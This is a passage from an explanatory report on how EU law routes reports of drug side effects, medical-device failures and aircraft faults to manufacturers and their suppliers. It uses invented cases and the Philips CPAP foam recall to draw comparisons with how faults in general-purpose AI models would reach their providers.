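| 27 March | The hospital tells the company that she was also taking another drug that can harm the liver | New day zero, with an update due by 11 April |

If the distributor had waited until 23 March to tell the company, the company would have had one day left to report the side effect. If it had waited until 30 March, the report would already have been six days late. If the woman had developed only a mild rash, the deadline would have been 7 June.

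French law also requires the hospital's doctor to report the case. If she reports it to the regional centre on 11 March, a separate 15-day period starts for the French authority, which must submit the report to EudraVigilance by 26 March. The database then contains two valid reports of the same case, and the company, the authority and EMA are supposed to work together to find such duplicates.

If the pharmacist had not happened to talk to the representative, the company might have had to wait for the authority's report. It would then have read about the woman only after she had been in hospital for more than three weeks, even though everyone had met their deadlines.

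### One address for every report

Until 22 November 2017, a company sent its serious cases to the authority of the country where the reaction had happened, and some authorities also wanted the non-serious ones. Since then, companies have sent all their reports to EudraVigilance, which automatically forwards each one on receipt to the authority in the country concerned. In the Lyon case, the Irish company submits a single report on 20 March, and EudraVigilance sends a copy to the French authority.

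The change also altered how reports travel in the other direction. National authorities used to send companies the reports they had received from doctors and patients about those companies' products. Now they put the reports into EudraVigilance, and the directive leaves companies to access them there. Access goes by active ingredient, so a company can also see at least the main details of reports about rival versions of its drug. (Whether anyone can find patterns in the pooled data is a separate matter.)

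So the authorities' duty to forward reports became a duty to make them available. This saves the authorities a great deal of forwarding, but a company that doesn't check for reports won't learn of them, so the rules require companies to check. Under the 2025 amendment, companies "shall monitor" the data in EudraVigilance and use it alongside their other sources. EMA dates that change to August 2025. Before then, a pilot scheme had limited the duty of continuous monitoring to companies with ingredients on a special list.

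The amended rule sets no interval for these checks. If the Irish company checks once a month, it could read the French authority's report of 26 March as late as the end of April. The company wouldn't have to submit that report again, since it is already in EudraVigilance. It normally wouldn't question the doctor directly either. The authority handles the follow-up and may involve the company.

### The person responsible and the periodic report

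Every licence holder must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance permanently available. This named individual lives and works in the EU and is responsible for setting up and running the company's safety system. The authorities have the person's contact details. Under the 2012 regulation, the company must give this person enough authority to influence how the system works, and a medically trained colleague must assist if the person isn't medically trained.

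This person, or a deputy, decides who can see the company's data in EudraVigilance, according to a question-and-answer document on the 2017 system republished by FDAnews (2017). An outside contractor whose account belongs to the company's headquarters can see all of the company's case reports. This makes it easy to hire a specialist firm to do the monitoring, but it also gives the company good reason to choose that firm carefully.

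Individual reports can each look unremarkable, so most companies must also periodically submit an overall assessment of the medicine's benefits and risks. These periodic safety update reports include sales figures and an estimate of how many people took the drug, because ten cases of jaundice are more worrying among a thousand patients than among a million. By default, a company submits a report every six months for the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. EMA publishes a list that sets different dates for many ingredients, partly so that companies selling the same ingredient report at the same time. Makers of generics are mostly exempt unless the authorities ask for a report.

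Periodic reports are too slow for urgent new safety information. They are generally not meant for it, and companies should report it through other procedures (EMA, 2026). The guidance on one of those procedures gives a company three working days to notify the authorities after concluding that a safety problem needs urgent attention.

### What the supplier of the ingredient hears

Title IX does not require the Irish company to tell the producer of its active ingredient about the woman in Lyon. The producer may sell the same ingredient to a dozen other drug companies and never see a report of a side effect.

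An ingredient's manufacturer will probably hear of a side effect if the drug company suspects a bad batch. Manufacturing rules require companies to investigate possible quality defects, and it is hard to investigate an ingredient without asking the firm that made it. If the reporter recorded the batch number, the company can tell which delivery to ask about. But if the company thinks a patient's jaundice is an ordinary side effect of a properly made drug, it has no reason to contact the ingredient's manufacturer.

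Suppliers forward reports they receive by accident to the licence holder. The leaflet sometimes names the manufacturer as well as the licence holder, so a patient may write to the wrong one. Medicines for Europe argues that manufacturing rules and the manufacturer's own procedures already cover forwarding these reports, and that no extra safety agreement is necessary. This is the industry's reading, and the industry has an interest in less paperwork, but it fits the general design, in which reports from patients, distributors and suppliers all end up with the company that holds the licence and can change the leaflet or recall the product.

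How the medicines rules would apply to an AI model provider depends on which of these companies it resembles. A provider that resembles the licence holder would be treated as knowing whatever its contracted partners know, but one that resembles the producer of an active ingredient would have almost no right to be told about adverse events.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has just replaced the underlying legislation. National governments adopted the reform in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026), and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation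 adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European research network on medicines for children. The law firm D Young & Co notes that member states have 24 months from the directive's entry into force to write it into national law.

The current rules on reporting side effects apply until the new ones take over, so the company in the Lyon case would still have 15 days to report in 2027. The Commission's original 2023 proposal kept both the 15-day and the 90-day deadlines. Most of the public argument over the new rules has been about how long drug companies can keep competitors off the market.

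Inspectors' powers will widen somewhat under the compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026). A national authority that sees a need can inspect third parties that a licence holder has contracted to perform "certain of its tasks". It can also examine the premises and records of any firm that the licence holder employs for pharmacovigilance. Inspectors could use either provision to visit the French distributor if it had taken on safety work for the Irish company, but not to visit the doctor who treated the woman.

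## How does a device maker hear of a failure in a hospital?

Any company that imports or distributes a medical device in the EU must immediately forward complaints about suspected incidents to the manufacturer. The law imposes this duty directly, whereas a drug company has to write it into contracts with its partners. Under EU law, the duty does not apply to hospitals or to the firm that made the device's battery or software. That firm also has no right to be told of failures.

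The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the MDR, sets the rules. It has applied since May 2021 and covers devices from plasters to pacemakers. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as finding tumours in scans. General-purpose software is not a device, even in a hospital, so the MDR does not cover an ordinary chatbot that a doctor asks about a dose.

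In an invented case, a Korean company makes an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a steady rate. On 4 May 2026 the battery fails in a pump at a Porto hospital, and the pump shuts down without sounding an alarm. A nurse notices within a minute and fetches another pump, and the patient is unharmed.

### Relay duties along the supply chain

A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative may never handle the device, but its address is on the label, so a hospital might write to it. Under Article 11, the representative must immediately inform the manufacturer of complaints and reports from health professionals, patients and users about suspected incidents. If the manufacturer changes representatives, the agreement governing the change must require the old one to keep forwarding any complaints and reports it receives.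 The representative can also be liable for defective devices if the manufacturer has not met its own obligations, so it has an interest of its own in passing reports on.

The importer, which places the pump on the EU market, has a similar duty under Article 13 to forward complaints immediately to both the manufacturer and the representative. It must also keep a register of complaints, non-conforming devices, recalls and withdrawals, and answer the other companies' questions when they investigate a complaint.

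The Porto hospital would most likely phone the distributor that sold it the pump. Article 14 requires the distributor to forward the complaint to the manufacturer, the representative and the importer. The distributor must also keep the same kind of register and tell all three what it finds without waiting to be asked.

| Who learns of the failure | Must forward it to | Must keep a register? |
|---|---|---|
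| Authorised representative | Manufacturer | No |
| Importer | Manufacturer and authorised representative | Yes |
| Distributor | Manufacturer, authorised representative and importer | Yes |
| Hospital or patient | Nobody under the MDR, though national law may require a report | No |
| National authority | Manufacturer | Yes, a central record of reports |
| Supplier of a component | Nobody | No |

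The distributor has to forward the complaint even if it thinks the nurse forgot to plug the pump in. It doesn't have to decide whether the pump was at fault. Separately, if an importer or distributor has reason to believe that a device breaks the rules, it must tell the manufacturer and, if the risk is serious, the authorities as well.

These duties overlap, so a complaint can reach the manufacturer even if one company in the chain is careless. But "immediately" is not defined in days, and the manufacturer's own deadline starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the complaint. Under official guidance, that happens when the first employee or representative of its organisation receives the information. This might include the authorised representative but is unlikely to include an independent distributor. If a distributor held the Porto complaint for three weeks, it would be breaking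 the law, but the Korean company would still have its full reporting period. A drug company in that position would already have missed its deadline.

Second-hand equipment is another weak point. The MDR does not harmonise the rules for reselling devices after they enter service, so a hospital that bought a pump from another hospital may have no distributor to complain to.

### When the hospital tells an authority

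The nurse in Porto could report the failure to the national device authority instead. Article 87 only requires member states to encourage such reports, for example through information campaigns, and to make them possible. Some countries go further, such as Germany, which requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents to its national authority. The MDR has no equivalent to the American rule that hospitals must tell the manufacturer directly, within ten working days, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.

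An authority that receives a report of a suspected serious incident must make sure that the manufacturer learns of it without delay. The manufacturer can then accept that the incident was serious and file its own report, or submit a statement explaining why it disagrees. If the authority isn't convinced, it can demand the report anyway.

This is stronger than the arrangement for medicines, where drug companies have to look for such reports themselves. But the manufacturer has to give an explanation only for reports that reached an authority. If the Porto complaint goes through the distributor, the manufacturer decides on its own whether the incident was serious, and an outsider may never see the reasoning unless an inspector opens the file.

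### What the manufacturer must report

An incident under the MDR can be a malfunction, a confusing control or a mistake in the instructions. It is serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The Porto failure therefore counts as serious although nobody was hurt, but a comparable near miss would not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

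| What happened | Latest day for the report, counted from awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

These deadlines are outer limits. The manufacturer should report as soon as it considers a link with the device reasonably possible, and it can send an incomplete report first. If it is unsure whether an incident qualifies, it still has to report within the deadline. If the distributor forwards the Porto complaint on 6 May, the pump company has until 21 May to report it. If the patient had died, it would have had until 16 May.

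Less serious problems matter mainly in large numbers, and Article 88 covers them through trend reporting. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly change the device's balance of benefits and risks.

Suppose the company expects 20 false battery alarms a month from the 10,000 pumps in use. If the alarms occur at random, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, and most months will have between 11 and 29 alarms. A month with 24 alarms would be little evidence of a problem, but 45 would be very hard to explain by chance.

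The MDR lets the manufacturer choose the statistical method and observation period but requires it to set them out in its monitoring plan. The manufacturer also estimates the expected rate and sorts the complaints into categories. These decisions all affect what counts as a rise. For example, ten shutdowns caused by batteries would stand out in their own category but might go unnoticed among "power problems" that include every loose plug.

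### Getting the warning back to the hospital

After reporting a serious incident, the manufacturer has to investigate and send the authority a final report. It must tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could hide the cause. The authority monitors the investigation and can step in or start its own.

If the pump company replaces the batteries in pumps it has already sold, that is a field safety corrective action, as recalls and software fixes can be. The company has to tell the authorities before it acts, unless the matter is urgent. This applies even if it acts only in Korea, provided the same pump is on sale in the EU and the cause isn't confined to Korea.

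Users hear about a malfunction through a field safety notice. Under Article 89, the notice must identify the affected devices, including by their unique device identifiers, describe the malfunction "without understating the level of risk", and tell users what to do. The authority normally sees a draft first, and the final notice is meant to be public in EUDAMED, the EU's device database.

### The firm that made the battery

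The supplier of the failed battery may sell the same model to several other device makers. The MDR's vigilance articles don't require the supplier to report failures to an authority or to its other customers. The pump company doesn't have to tell the supplier what happened in Porto. Article 10 requires the manufacturer's quality system to cover the "selection and control" of suppliers. Authorities can inspect a supplier's premises, but that doesn't oblige anyone to send the supplier complaints.

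What the battery firm learns therefore depends on its contract, usually a quality agreement. ISO 13485, the quality standard that most device makers follow, calls for written agreements under which suppliers tell manufacturers about changes to a part before making them. This information goes from supplier to customer, as does the documentation that model providers owe their customers under the AI Act. When a manufacturer suspects that a part caused a failure, it tells the supplier, because it will probably need the supplier's help to find the cause. If the pump company blames its own software, or simply sends Porto a new pump, the battery firm may not hear about the failure.

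Different rules apply to parts sold separately. A supplier that sells a part as a medical device in its own right has all the duties of a manufacturer. A company selling spare parts must have evidence that they don't make the device less safe, and a spare part that significantly changes the device's performance counts as a device itself. These rules don't cover a battery that the pump company installs in its own factory.

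A general-purpose AI model inside a medical product would normally be in the battery's position. If a company uses such a model to build software that drafts radiology reports, and the software leaves out a tumour, the company has to report the incident, but not to the model provider. Other companies using the same model may not hear of it either. They could read the field safety notice, which has to identify the finished product and its manufacturer but doesn't have to name the model.

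### Eleven years of crumbling foam

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company, makes ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air into the airways of people whose breathing stops during sleep. After complaints about a rattling noise, the company packed industrial foam into the machines to muffle it, according to PBS's *Investigation finds Philips hid safety issues with its CPAP machines for years*. Users then began reporting black particles, dirt and dust inside the devices. The foam was a type of polyurethane that can break down in heat and humidity, so it was poorly suited to machines full of warm, moist air.

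The first complaints of degraded foam reached Philips in 2010, MassDevice reports. By 2015 the company had at least 25 complaints that specifically described the foam falling apart, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Philips began a recall in June 2021, which grew to cover about 5.5 million devices. Outside the United States, it announced the recall as a field safety notice.

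Philips says the early complaints were limited and that it assessed them case by case. Its spokesman said in a statement in Fierce Biotech's *'This is not a good situation'* that the executive committee learned of the issue and its potential significance in early 2021 and then acted. According to a later ProPublica article, the company has also said it initially did not think the old complaints needed reporting. Former engineers and safety supervisors dispute this account. MD+DI's *Philips Accused of a Dangerous Secret* reports that one former compliance supervisor told reporters that people inside the company "knew for a long time".

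Counts of the backlog vary by source. The two newsrooms found more than 3,700 complaints that Philips had withheld from the US regulator, FDA. FDA inspectors found that the company had inadequately addressed hundreds of thousands of complaints, according to RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics*. The larger figure presumably includes many complaints that nobody had traced to the foam.

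Most of these events happened in the United States under American rules, and the MDR began to apply only about three weeks before the recall. The case still tests the idea behind relay duties, because the complaints did reach the manufacturer. Better forwarding by distributors would have added to the complaints that Philips was already assessing one by one. Roche had the same problem with its 80,000 unassessed reports.

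Trend reporting might have helped, depending on how Philips sorted the complaints. Two dozen reports of disintegrating foam are alarming if the expected number is zero. They would be easy to miss if Philips filed them under "dirt and dust", where many complaints would be expected with millions of machines in dusty bedrooms.

Court documents described by Fierce Biotech include emails about the foam's durability between Polymer Technologies, which supplied the foam, and William T. Burnett, which produced it. A customer of Polymer had received reports in autumn 2015 of foam breaking down after five years of use. In 2016 and again in 2018, Burnett's representative advised that a polyether-based foam would last longer. A supplier could therefore have provided a useful part of the diagnosis at least five years before the recall. If two European suppliers exchanged these emails today, the MDR would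 not require either company to alert an authority or anyone else who had bought the foam for a similar use.

The foam may have been sound but unsuited to where it was used. An AI model that is adequate for drafting emails can fail in the same way when a downstream provider uses it to summarise drug doses. It is still worth reporting such failures to the supplier, which may recognise the mismatch before its customer does.

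The warning was also slow to reach distributors. About two months before the recall, Philips stopped shipping the machines but didn't tell distributors to stop supplying those they already had. Fierce Biotech's *Philips chief OK'd distribution of defective CPAP machines* reports that the company said it could not do so without an authorised recall. In the same two months, the newsrooms reported, internal tests found the risk to patients "unacceptable". The MDR would leave less room for such a delay, because a manufacturer with reason to believe that its device breaks the rules must immediately take corrective action and inform its distributors.

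MassDevice counted 105,000 reports to FDA between April 2021 and the newsrooms' investigation in 2023, including 385 reports of deaths associated with the foam problem. The number of reports suggests that users who had no reason to suspect their machines before the recall began to suspect them afterwards. The reports don't establish how many people the foam harmed, since many users had other illnesses. Philips later said its tests showed that appreciable harm was unlikely, but FDA considered those tests inadequate.

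### The proposal to double a deadline

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the device rules (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Manufacturers would get 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that do not involve a public health threat, death or serious deterioration of health, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. An incident is serious only if it caused, or might have caused, one of these outcomes, so the longer deadline would apply largely to near misses. The pump company would have until 5 June to report the Porto failure.

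Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, explains that an evaluation of the current rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays in getting devices to patients. *EU Commission proposes reform of the Medical Devices Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists the longer deadline among the measures to cut paperwork. There is a reasonable case for the change, because nobody has been badly hurt in a near miss and a report written after a month may identify the cause. But the same failure could harm another patient in the meantime, since a nurse may not be nearby to step in.

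Fifteen extra days would have made almost no difference in the Philips case. Another part of the proposal might matter more for slow failures like the foam's. Makers of higher-risk devices currently have to update their periodic safety reports at least once a year. Under the proposal, they would update them after the first year and then every two years, or after a significant change, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). A gradual rise in complaints could then go unexamined for longer.

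Some parts of the reform would strengthen monitoring. The reform would make it mandatory to notify authorities of cybersecurity incidents, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, and the European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate their vigilance work.

RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the trade association MedTech Europe welcomed the proposal but said it didn't go far enough. Patient groups worry that it goes too far. IDF Europe's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026), from a federation representing people with diabetes, argues that lighter checks before sale call for stronger incident reporting afterwards. It also objects to less frequent safety reports for devices such as continuous glucose monitors, which people use every day to make treatment decisions. It criticises the overall balance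 of the proposal and doesn't single out the 30-day deadline.

The Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, which the trade association Pharma Deutschland welcomed in *MDR-Reform* on 3 December 2026. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the national governments then have to agree on a final text. Those talks could start around the end of the year, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's July article *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026). Until a new law applies, manufacturers have 15 days to report.

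The reform could also affect the companies that supply AI models to device makers, because it would change the AI Act's list of product laws. If AI in medical devices falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, device makers will no longer need the written agreement with their model supplier that Article 25(4) requires. That agreement would have been a natural place for a clause on reporting failures. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies and so has an interest in independent checks, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

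## How does an aircraft or parts maker hear of a fault in service?

An airline or repair shop in the EU that discovers a dangerous fault must report it to an aviation authority and to the company that designed the aircraft. The best-known law on the subject, Regulation 376/2014, mainly covers the reports to authorities. Makers get their reports under separate rules for the companies that design, operate and repair aircraft.

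In an imaginary example, a Polish airline owns a regional airliner. An Italian company holds the design approval for the aircraft, and a German company holds the one for its engines. On 8 June 2026, as the aircraft approaches Prague, a warning shows low oil pressure in one engine. The captain throttles that engine back and lands normally. The next day a mechanic at a Czech repair shop finds a cracked oil pipe.

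### Reports to the authorities

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers "occurrences", which are events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if left uncorrected. The cracked pipe counts even though nobody was hurt.

The duty to report falls on individuals. It covers the captain, air traffic controllers, mechanics, the staff who sign an aircraft back into service, people who design or build aircraft, airport safety staff, and ground crews who fuel, load, de-ice or tow aircraft. Passengers don't have to report, and flight attendants normally don't either, but anyone may report voluntarily.

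Implementing Regulation 2015/1018 lists the reportable events, so these people don't have to work out for themselves what is reportable. According to *Regulation 376/2014* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, the list has separate parts for flying, for technical faults and maintenance, for air navigation, for airports, and for simpler aircraft such as gliders and balloons. *AMC 20-8A Occurrence reporting* (2020), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has a similar list for companies based outside the EU. It includes serious structural cracks, serious leaks of fuel or oil, parts of unknown origin, and maintenance instructions misleading enough to cause significant errors. A mechanic still has to judge whether a leak is "serious", but that is a narrower question than whether it threatens aviation safety.

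The captain has 72 hours after becoming aware of an event to report it to the airline, which then has 72 hours to report it to the authority. The authority can therefore legally hear of a fault six days after the captain does. In the worst cases, such as an engine that bursts and damages the aircraft's structure, EASA expects immediate notice by the fastest means available, followed by a report within 72 hours.

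EASA explained in 2019, in answers to common questions, that an organisation becomes aware of an event when someone there recognises it as reportable. For events in the flight data that airliners record automatically, the time limit for reporting starts when the person responsible for analysing the data detects the event. An airline could therefore have a recording of a dangerous approach for weeks before the time limit starts.

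National governments can't shorten the 72-hour limit for individuals. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* gives a 36-hour national limit as an example of what the law forbids. Under the same guidance, a fault on a military flight is reportable if it reveals an unsafe condition in the aircraft's civil design. Even if the flight was outside the civil rules, the fault matters if other aircraft share the design.

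Every airline, repair shop and maker must also run a system for voluntary reports of hazards that aren't on the mandatory list, and so must each member state and EASA. If a voluntary report may involve a real safety risk, the organisation must send it to the authority "in a timely manner", with no limit in hours.

Organisations must analyse the reports they collect and take any action needed. If they find an actual or potential safety risk, they send the authority their preliminary findings and planned action within 30 days of the original report. Final results are due, in principle, within three months. The authority can ask for the analysis of any event it knows about and insist on further action if the response is inadequate.

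National authorities and EASA share the reports through an EU database, the European Central Repository. Makers can't search it directly, but they can request information about their own equipment. If Regulation 376/2014 were the only law, the Polish and Czech authorities would both know about the oil leak by mid-June, but the German company that could redesign the pipe might not.

### Reports to the maker

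Veron and Balzano (2026), in *Guidance to comply with the EASA occurrence reporting requirements*, a webinar for EASA, explain that the practice of reporting to makers comes from the standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Those standards call for airlines and repair shops to report faults and defects to the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design. Three sets of EU rules make this a legal duty.

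Airlines must report faults under ORO.GEN.160, an EU rule that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The British text, CAA's *ORO.GEN.160 Occurrence reporting*, requires an airline to tell both the authority and the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design about malfunctions and technical defects that have or may have endangered safe operation. The airline must do so within 72 hours of identifying the problem. Airlines must also report errors or ambiguities in certain approved data that comes with the aircraft.

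The CAA's *CAMO.A.160 Occurrence reporting*, also a British version of an EU rule, applies the same duty to airworthiness managers. These are firms or airline departments that keep track of the maintenance each aircraft needs.

Point 145.A.60 of the European Union's maintenance rules requires repair shops to send a report to the design approval holder "of the aircraft or component". They must also tell whoever is responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy or, for a component, the customer that ordered the work. Point 145.A.60 sets a 72-hour limit only for shops based outside the EU. Regulation 376/2014 sets the same limit for EU shops, but for their report to the authority. A shop would probably send both reports together.

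| Who learns of the fault | Report to an authority | Report to a maker |
|---|---|---|
| Captain or mechanic | Normally through the employer | Normally through the employer |
| Airline | Yes | Organisation responsible for the aircraft's design |
| Airworthiness manager | Yes | Organisation responsible for the aircraft's design |
| Repair shop | Yes | Design approval holder of the aircraft or component |
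| Producer of a part | Yes, if a deviation from the design could make an aircraft unsafe | Design approval holder, and any other producer it supplied |
| Design approval holder | Yes, if the fault has caused or may cause an unsafe condition | Not applicable |
| Passenger | No | No |

CAA's *AMC2 CAMO.A.160 Occurrence reporting* explains that the reports go to the maker, as the design approval holder, so that it can issue service instructions to all owners and operators. The document also recommends asking the maker whether existing instructions already solve the problem.

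A repair shop may suspect a design fault without being able to tell whether it is dangerous. It can still report the fault voluntarily to the maker, which has the drawings and test results to assess it. An outsider therefore needs only a reason to suspect a particular product before contacting its maker.

Under EASA's guidance, a company that has reported a fault should answer the maker's questions and, if the owner agrees, hand over the affected part. The maker is expected to tell the company what it found. That feedback seems likely to encourage further reports, since a mechanic who never hears back may doubt that anyone read the last one.

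### What the maker has to do with a report

Under point 21.A.3A of the EU's design and production rules, the design approval holder must have a system for collecting, investigating and analysing reports of errors, near misses and hazards as well as failures. According to the guidance, which appears with the rule in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, the holder should look for adverse trends, compare failure rates with the assumptions behind the original approval, and keep all safety reports, since a report's significance may only become clear later.

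The maker must also tell the operators known to it how to report a fault. The Finnish company Patria, for instance, offers online and downloadable forms for reports to it as design approval holder (Patria's *Occurrence Reporting*). The EU's Code of Practice for AI models doesn't require such a channel.

If a fault has caused or may cause an unsafe condition, the maker must report it to EASA within 72 hours. The period begins when the maker identifies the possible unsafe condition, not when the airline's report arrives. This is reasonable because a single cracked pipe could be the result of a dropped spanner rather than a faulty part. But a slow investigation also postpones the deadline, so a maker could take four months to recognise a dangerous pattern and still report it on time.

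Reports to authorities provide a check on such delays. Under EASA's *21.B.10 Oversight documentation*, a national authority should alert EASA if it concludes that a maker under EASA's supervision never heard of a reportable event or didn't deal with it properly. EASA's 2019 answers recommend that the authority also check whether the reporter informed the other organisations concerned. Veron and Balzano tell airworthiness managers to list the parties they have informed in each report to EASA, which makes it easier to check who was told.

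This check might have helped in a case like Philips and its crumbling foam. An aviation authority would have had its own copies of the reportable complaints, though it would still have had to notice that they were related.

### Engines and parts with their own approval

An engine has its own type certificate, the document that approves its design, so the German company is a design approval holder with the same duties as the Italian one. Propellers have type certificates too, and some equipment, such as the small auxiliary engine that supplies power on the ground, has a separate EU authorisation. A firm that designs a major modification or repair can also hold an approval for it.

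If an airline can tell that a fault involves such a component, it should inform both the component's approval holder and the aircraft's. If a mechanic finds the fault in the component during maintenance, the repair shop needs to inform only the component's approval holder. The Czech shop can therefore report directly to the German engine maker, without relying on the Italian company to forward the report.

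An aircraft engine maker hears of failures from airlines and repair shops it may have no contract with, because they must report them to whoever holds the approval for the faulty component. The producer of a drug's active ingredient or of a medical pump's battery has no legal right to hear of failures from its customers.

This applies only to components with their own approval. The oil pipe is part of the engine's approved design, and the small firm that makes the pipe may have no design approval. The engine maker will contact that firm if the crack comes from a bad batch, but may have no reason to if the design is at fault.

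Producers must report their own mistakes. Suppose an approved pipe producer discovers in July that it used the wrong alloy in March. It must tell the design approval holder about every affected part it has released, and investigate with that company whether the mistake could make an aircraft unsafe. If it could, the producer must also report it to the authorities. If it supplied the pipes to another producer, it must tell that company too. The European Union also requires companies outside the EU to have reporting systems if they design or produce parts under its rules.

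The provider of an AI model with systemic risk has legal duties of its own, as an engine maker does, but companies that build on the model don't have to report faults to the provider.

### From a report to an airworthiness directive

A maker can respond to a fault by sending operators service instructions, but these are generally advice. EASA can make the work compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. It must issue one if it finds an unsafe condition that results from a deficiency in an aircraft or something installed on it and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. A mistake by one mechanic on one aircraft wouldn't normally require a directive.

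A condition is unsafe if there is factual evidence that it could lead to deaths, serious injuries or a large loss of safety margins, unless the probability of that outcome is within the limits set for approval. The evidence can come from service experience, analysis or tests, so EASA can act before a crash. An aircraft can meet every applicable requirement and still be unsafe, because approval relies on assumptions that can turn out to be wrong.

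If a crew's mistake contributed to an incident, EASA's guidance still calls for a check on whether the design of the controls or displays made the mistake easy. The remedy might then be a change to a manual, an inspection or a training programme, and EASA can make this compulsory too.

The maker proposes the repair or inspection, which EASA must approve, and then sends instructions to all known operators or owners. The directive identifies the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the action required, the time allowed and the date it takes effect. Repair shops must follow it too. Once the time has run out, an operator may not fly the aircraft until the work is done, unless EASA has accepted another solution. In an emergency the time allowed can be very short, as it was for the Airbus A320 family in November 2025.

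Grounding every aircraft at the first sign of trouble would be safest, but EASA also has to consider the disruption to air travel. Its guidance on large aircraft approaches this as a calculation. The target is no more than one catastrophe from technical causes in ten million flights or flying hours. Suppose a defect makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, and the aircraft flies with it for a tenth of its working life. The average risk over its life is then:

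0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the normal level

The guidance suggests that nearly doubling the risk may not be in the public interest, but that an average increase of about a third would probably be acceptable. If the aircraft spends a share *f* of its life at the tenfold risk, its average risk rises by 9*f*. An increase of one third therefore corresponds to an *f* of about 3.7%, or roughly 11 months in a 25-year life. Those 11 months would have to cover every such defect over the aircraft's life, so a single defect should use up only part of them.

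The figures depend on an estimate of how much more dangerous the defect is, which may be little better than a guess when only two cracked pipes have been found. But the method ties the time allowed for a repair to the danger, and the cost of a repair can't justify a significant long-term breach of the safety target.

### The oil leak, with dates

When the German engine maker reads the Czech shop's report, it searches its records and finds that a Greek airline reported an oil leak in April on a different aircraft model with the same engine. The engine maker had attributed that leak to poor maintenance. It now examines the cracked pipe and concludes that vibration is causing metal fatigue, which could affect every engine of this type.

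| Date in 2026 | Under Regulation 376/2014 | Under the design, operating and repair rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | The captain sees the warning and has until 11 June to tell the airline | |
| 9 June | The mechanic finds the crack and has until 12 June to tell the repair shop | |
| 10 June | The captain reports. The airline has until 13 June to tell the Polish authority | The airline has until 13 June to tell the aircraft maker |
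| 11 June | The mechanic reports. The shop has until 14 June to tell the Czech authority | The shop also has to tell the engine maker and the airline's airworthiness manager |
| 12 June | The airline and the shop send their reports to the two authorities | The aircraft maker and the engine maker receive theirs |
| 25 June | | The engine maker identifies a possible unsafe condition and has until 28 June to tell EASA |
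| 26 June | | The engine maker reports to EASA |
| 10 and 11 July | Preliminary findings are due from the airline and then the shop, if they have identified a safety risk | |
| 20 July | | EASA issues a directive, and the engine maker sends instructions to all known operators |
| 26 July | | The engine maker's first follow-up report to EASA is due |
| 10 and 11 September | Final results are due, in principle, from the airline and then the shop | |

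The engine maker hears of the crack four days after the warning light comes on, then investigates for 13 days. Neither the maker's conclusion nor EASA's directive has a fixed deadline, so the six weeks in this example could be much longer or, in an emergency, much shorter.

The airline and the repair shop may have little to add after their first report. Veron and Balzano explain that an organisation that manages airworthiness can close its report of a product fault as soon as it files it, because it isn't responsible for the product's design. EASA warns makers against rushing an analysis to finish within three months, since a hurried analysis may miss the root cause.

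If the Greek airline had not reported its leak in April, the engine maker would have had only one cracked pipe as evidence in June, and might well have blamed maintenance again.

### Protection for people who report

Suppose the Czech mechanic realises that he checked the same pipe in May and missed the crack. He could lose his job for reporting this honestly if his employer were free to use the report against him. The EU addresses this through "just culture", the rule that people aren't punished for honest mistakes they report, but are punished for gross negligence or wilful violations.

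Article 15 of the European Union regulation forbids governments, EASA and companies to use information about occurrences to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Article 16 then protects the people involved in several ways:

- **From the employer.** The repair shop may not penalise the mechanic on the basis of the report. This also protects colleagues whom the report mentions.
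- **From the state.** The Czech authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only from the report, although national criminal law takes precedence.
- **In disciplinary or administrative proceedings.** If proceedings start anyway, nobody may use the contents of the report against him.
- **From exposure.** His name must not go into the national database, and within the company only the staff who handle reports may normally see it.

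The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. The mechanic would probably still be protected if he looked at the pipe in poor light and missed a hairline crack, but probably not if he signed for an inspection he never did.

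Governments discussed how to define gross negligence while negotiating the regulation (Council of the European Union, 2013). The exception had to be narrow enough not to deter people from reporting, but broad enough that reckless conduct wasn't protected. The final text sets a high threshold for gross negligence, though a mechanic deciding whether to report can't be sure how an employer or a court will apply it.

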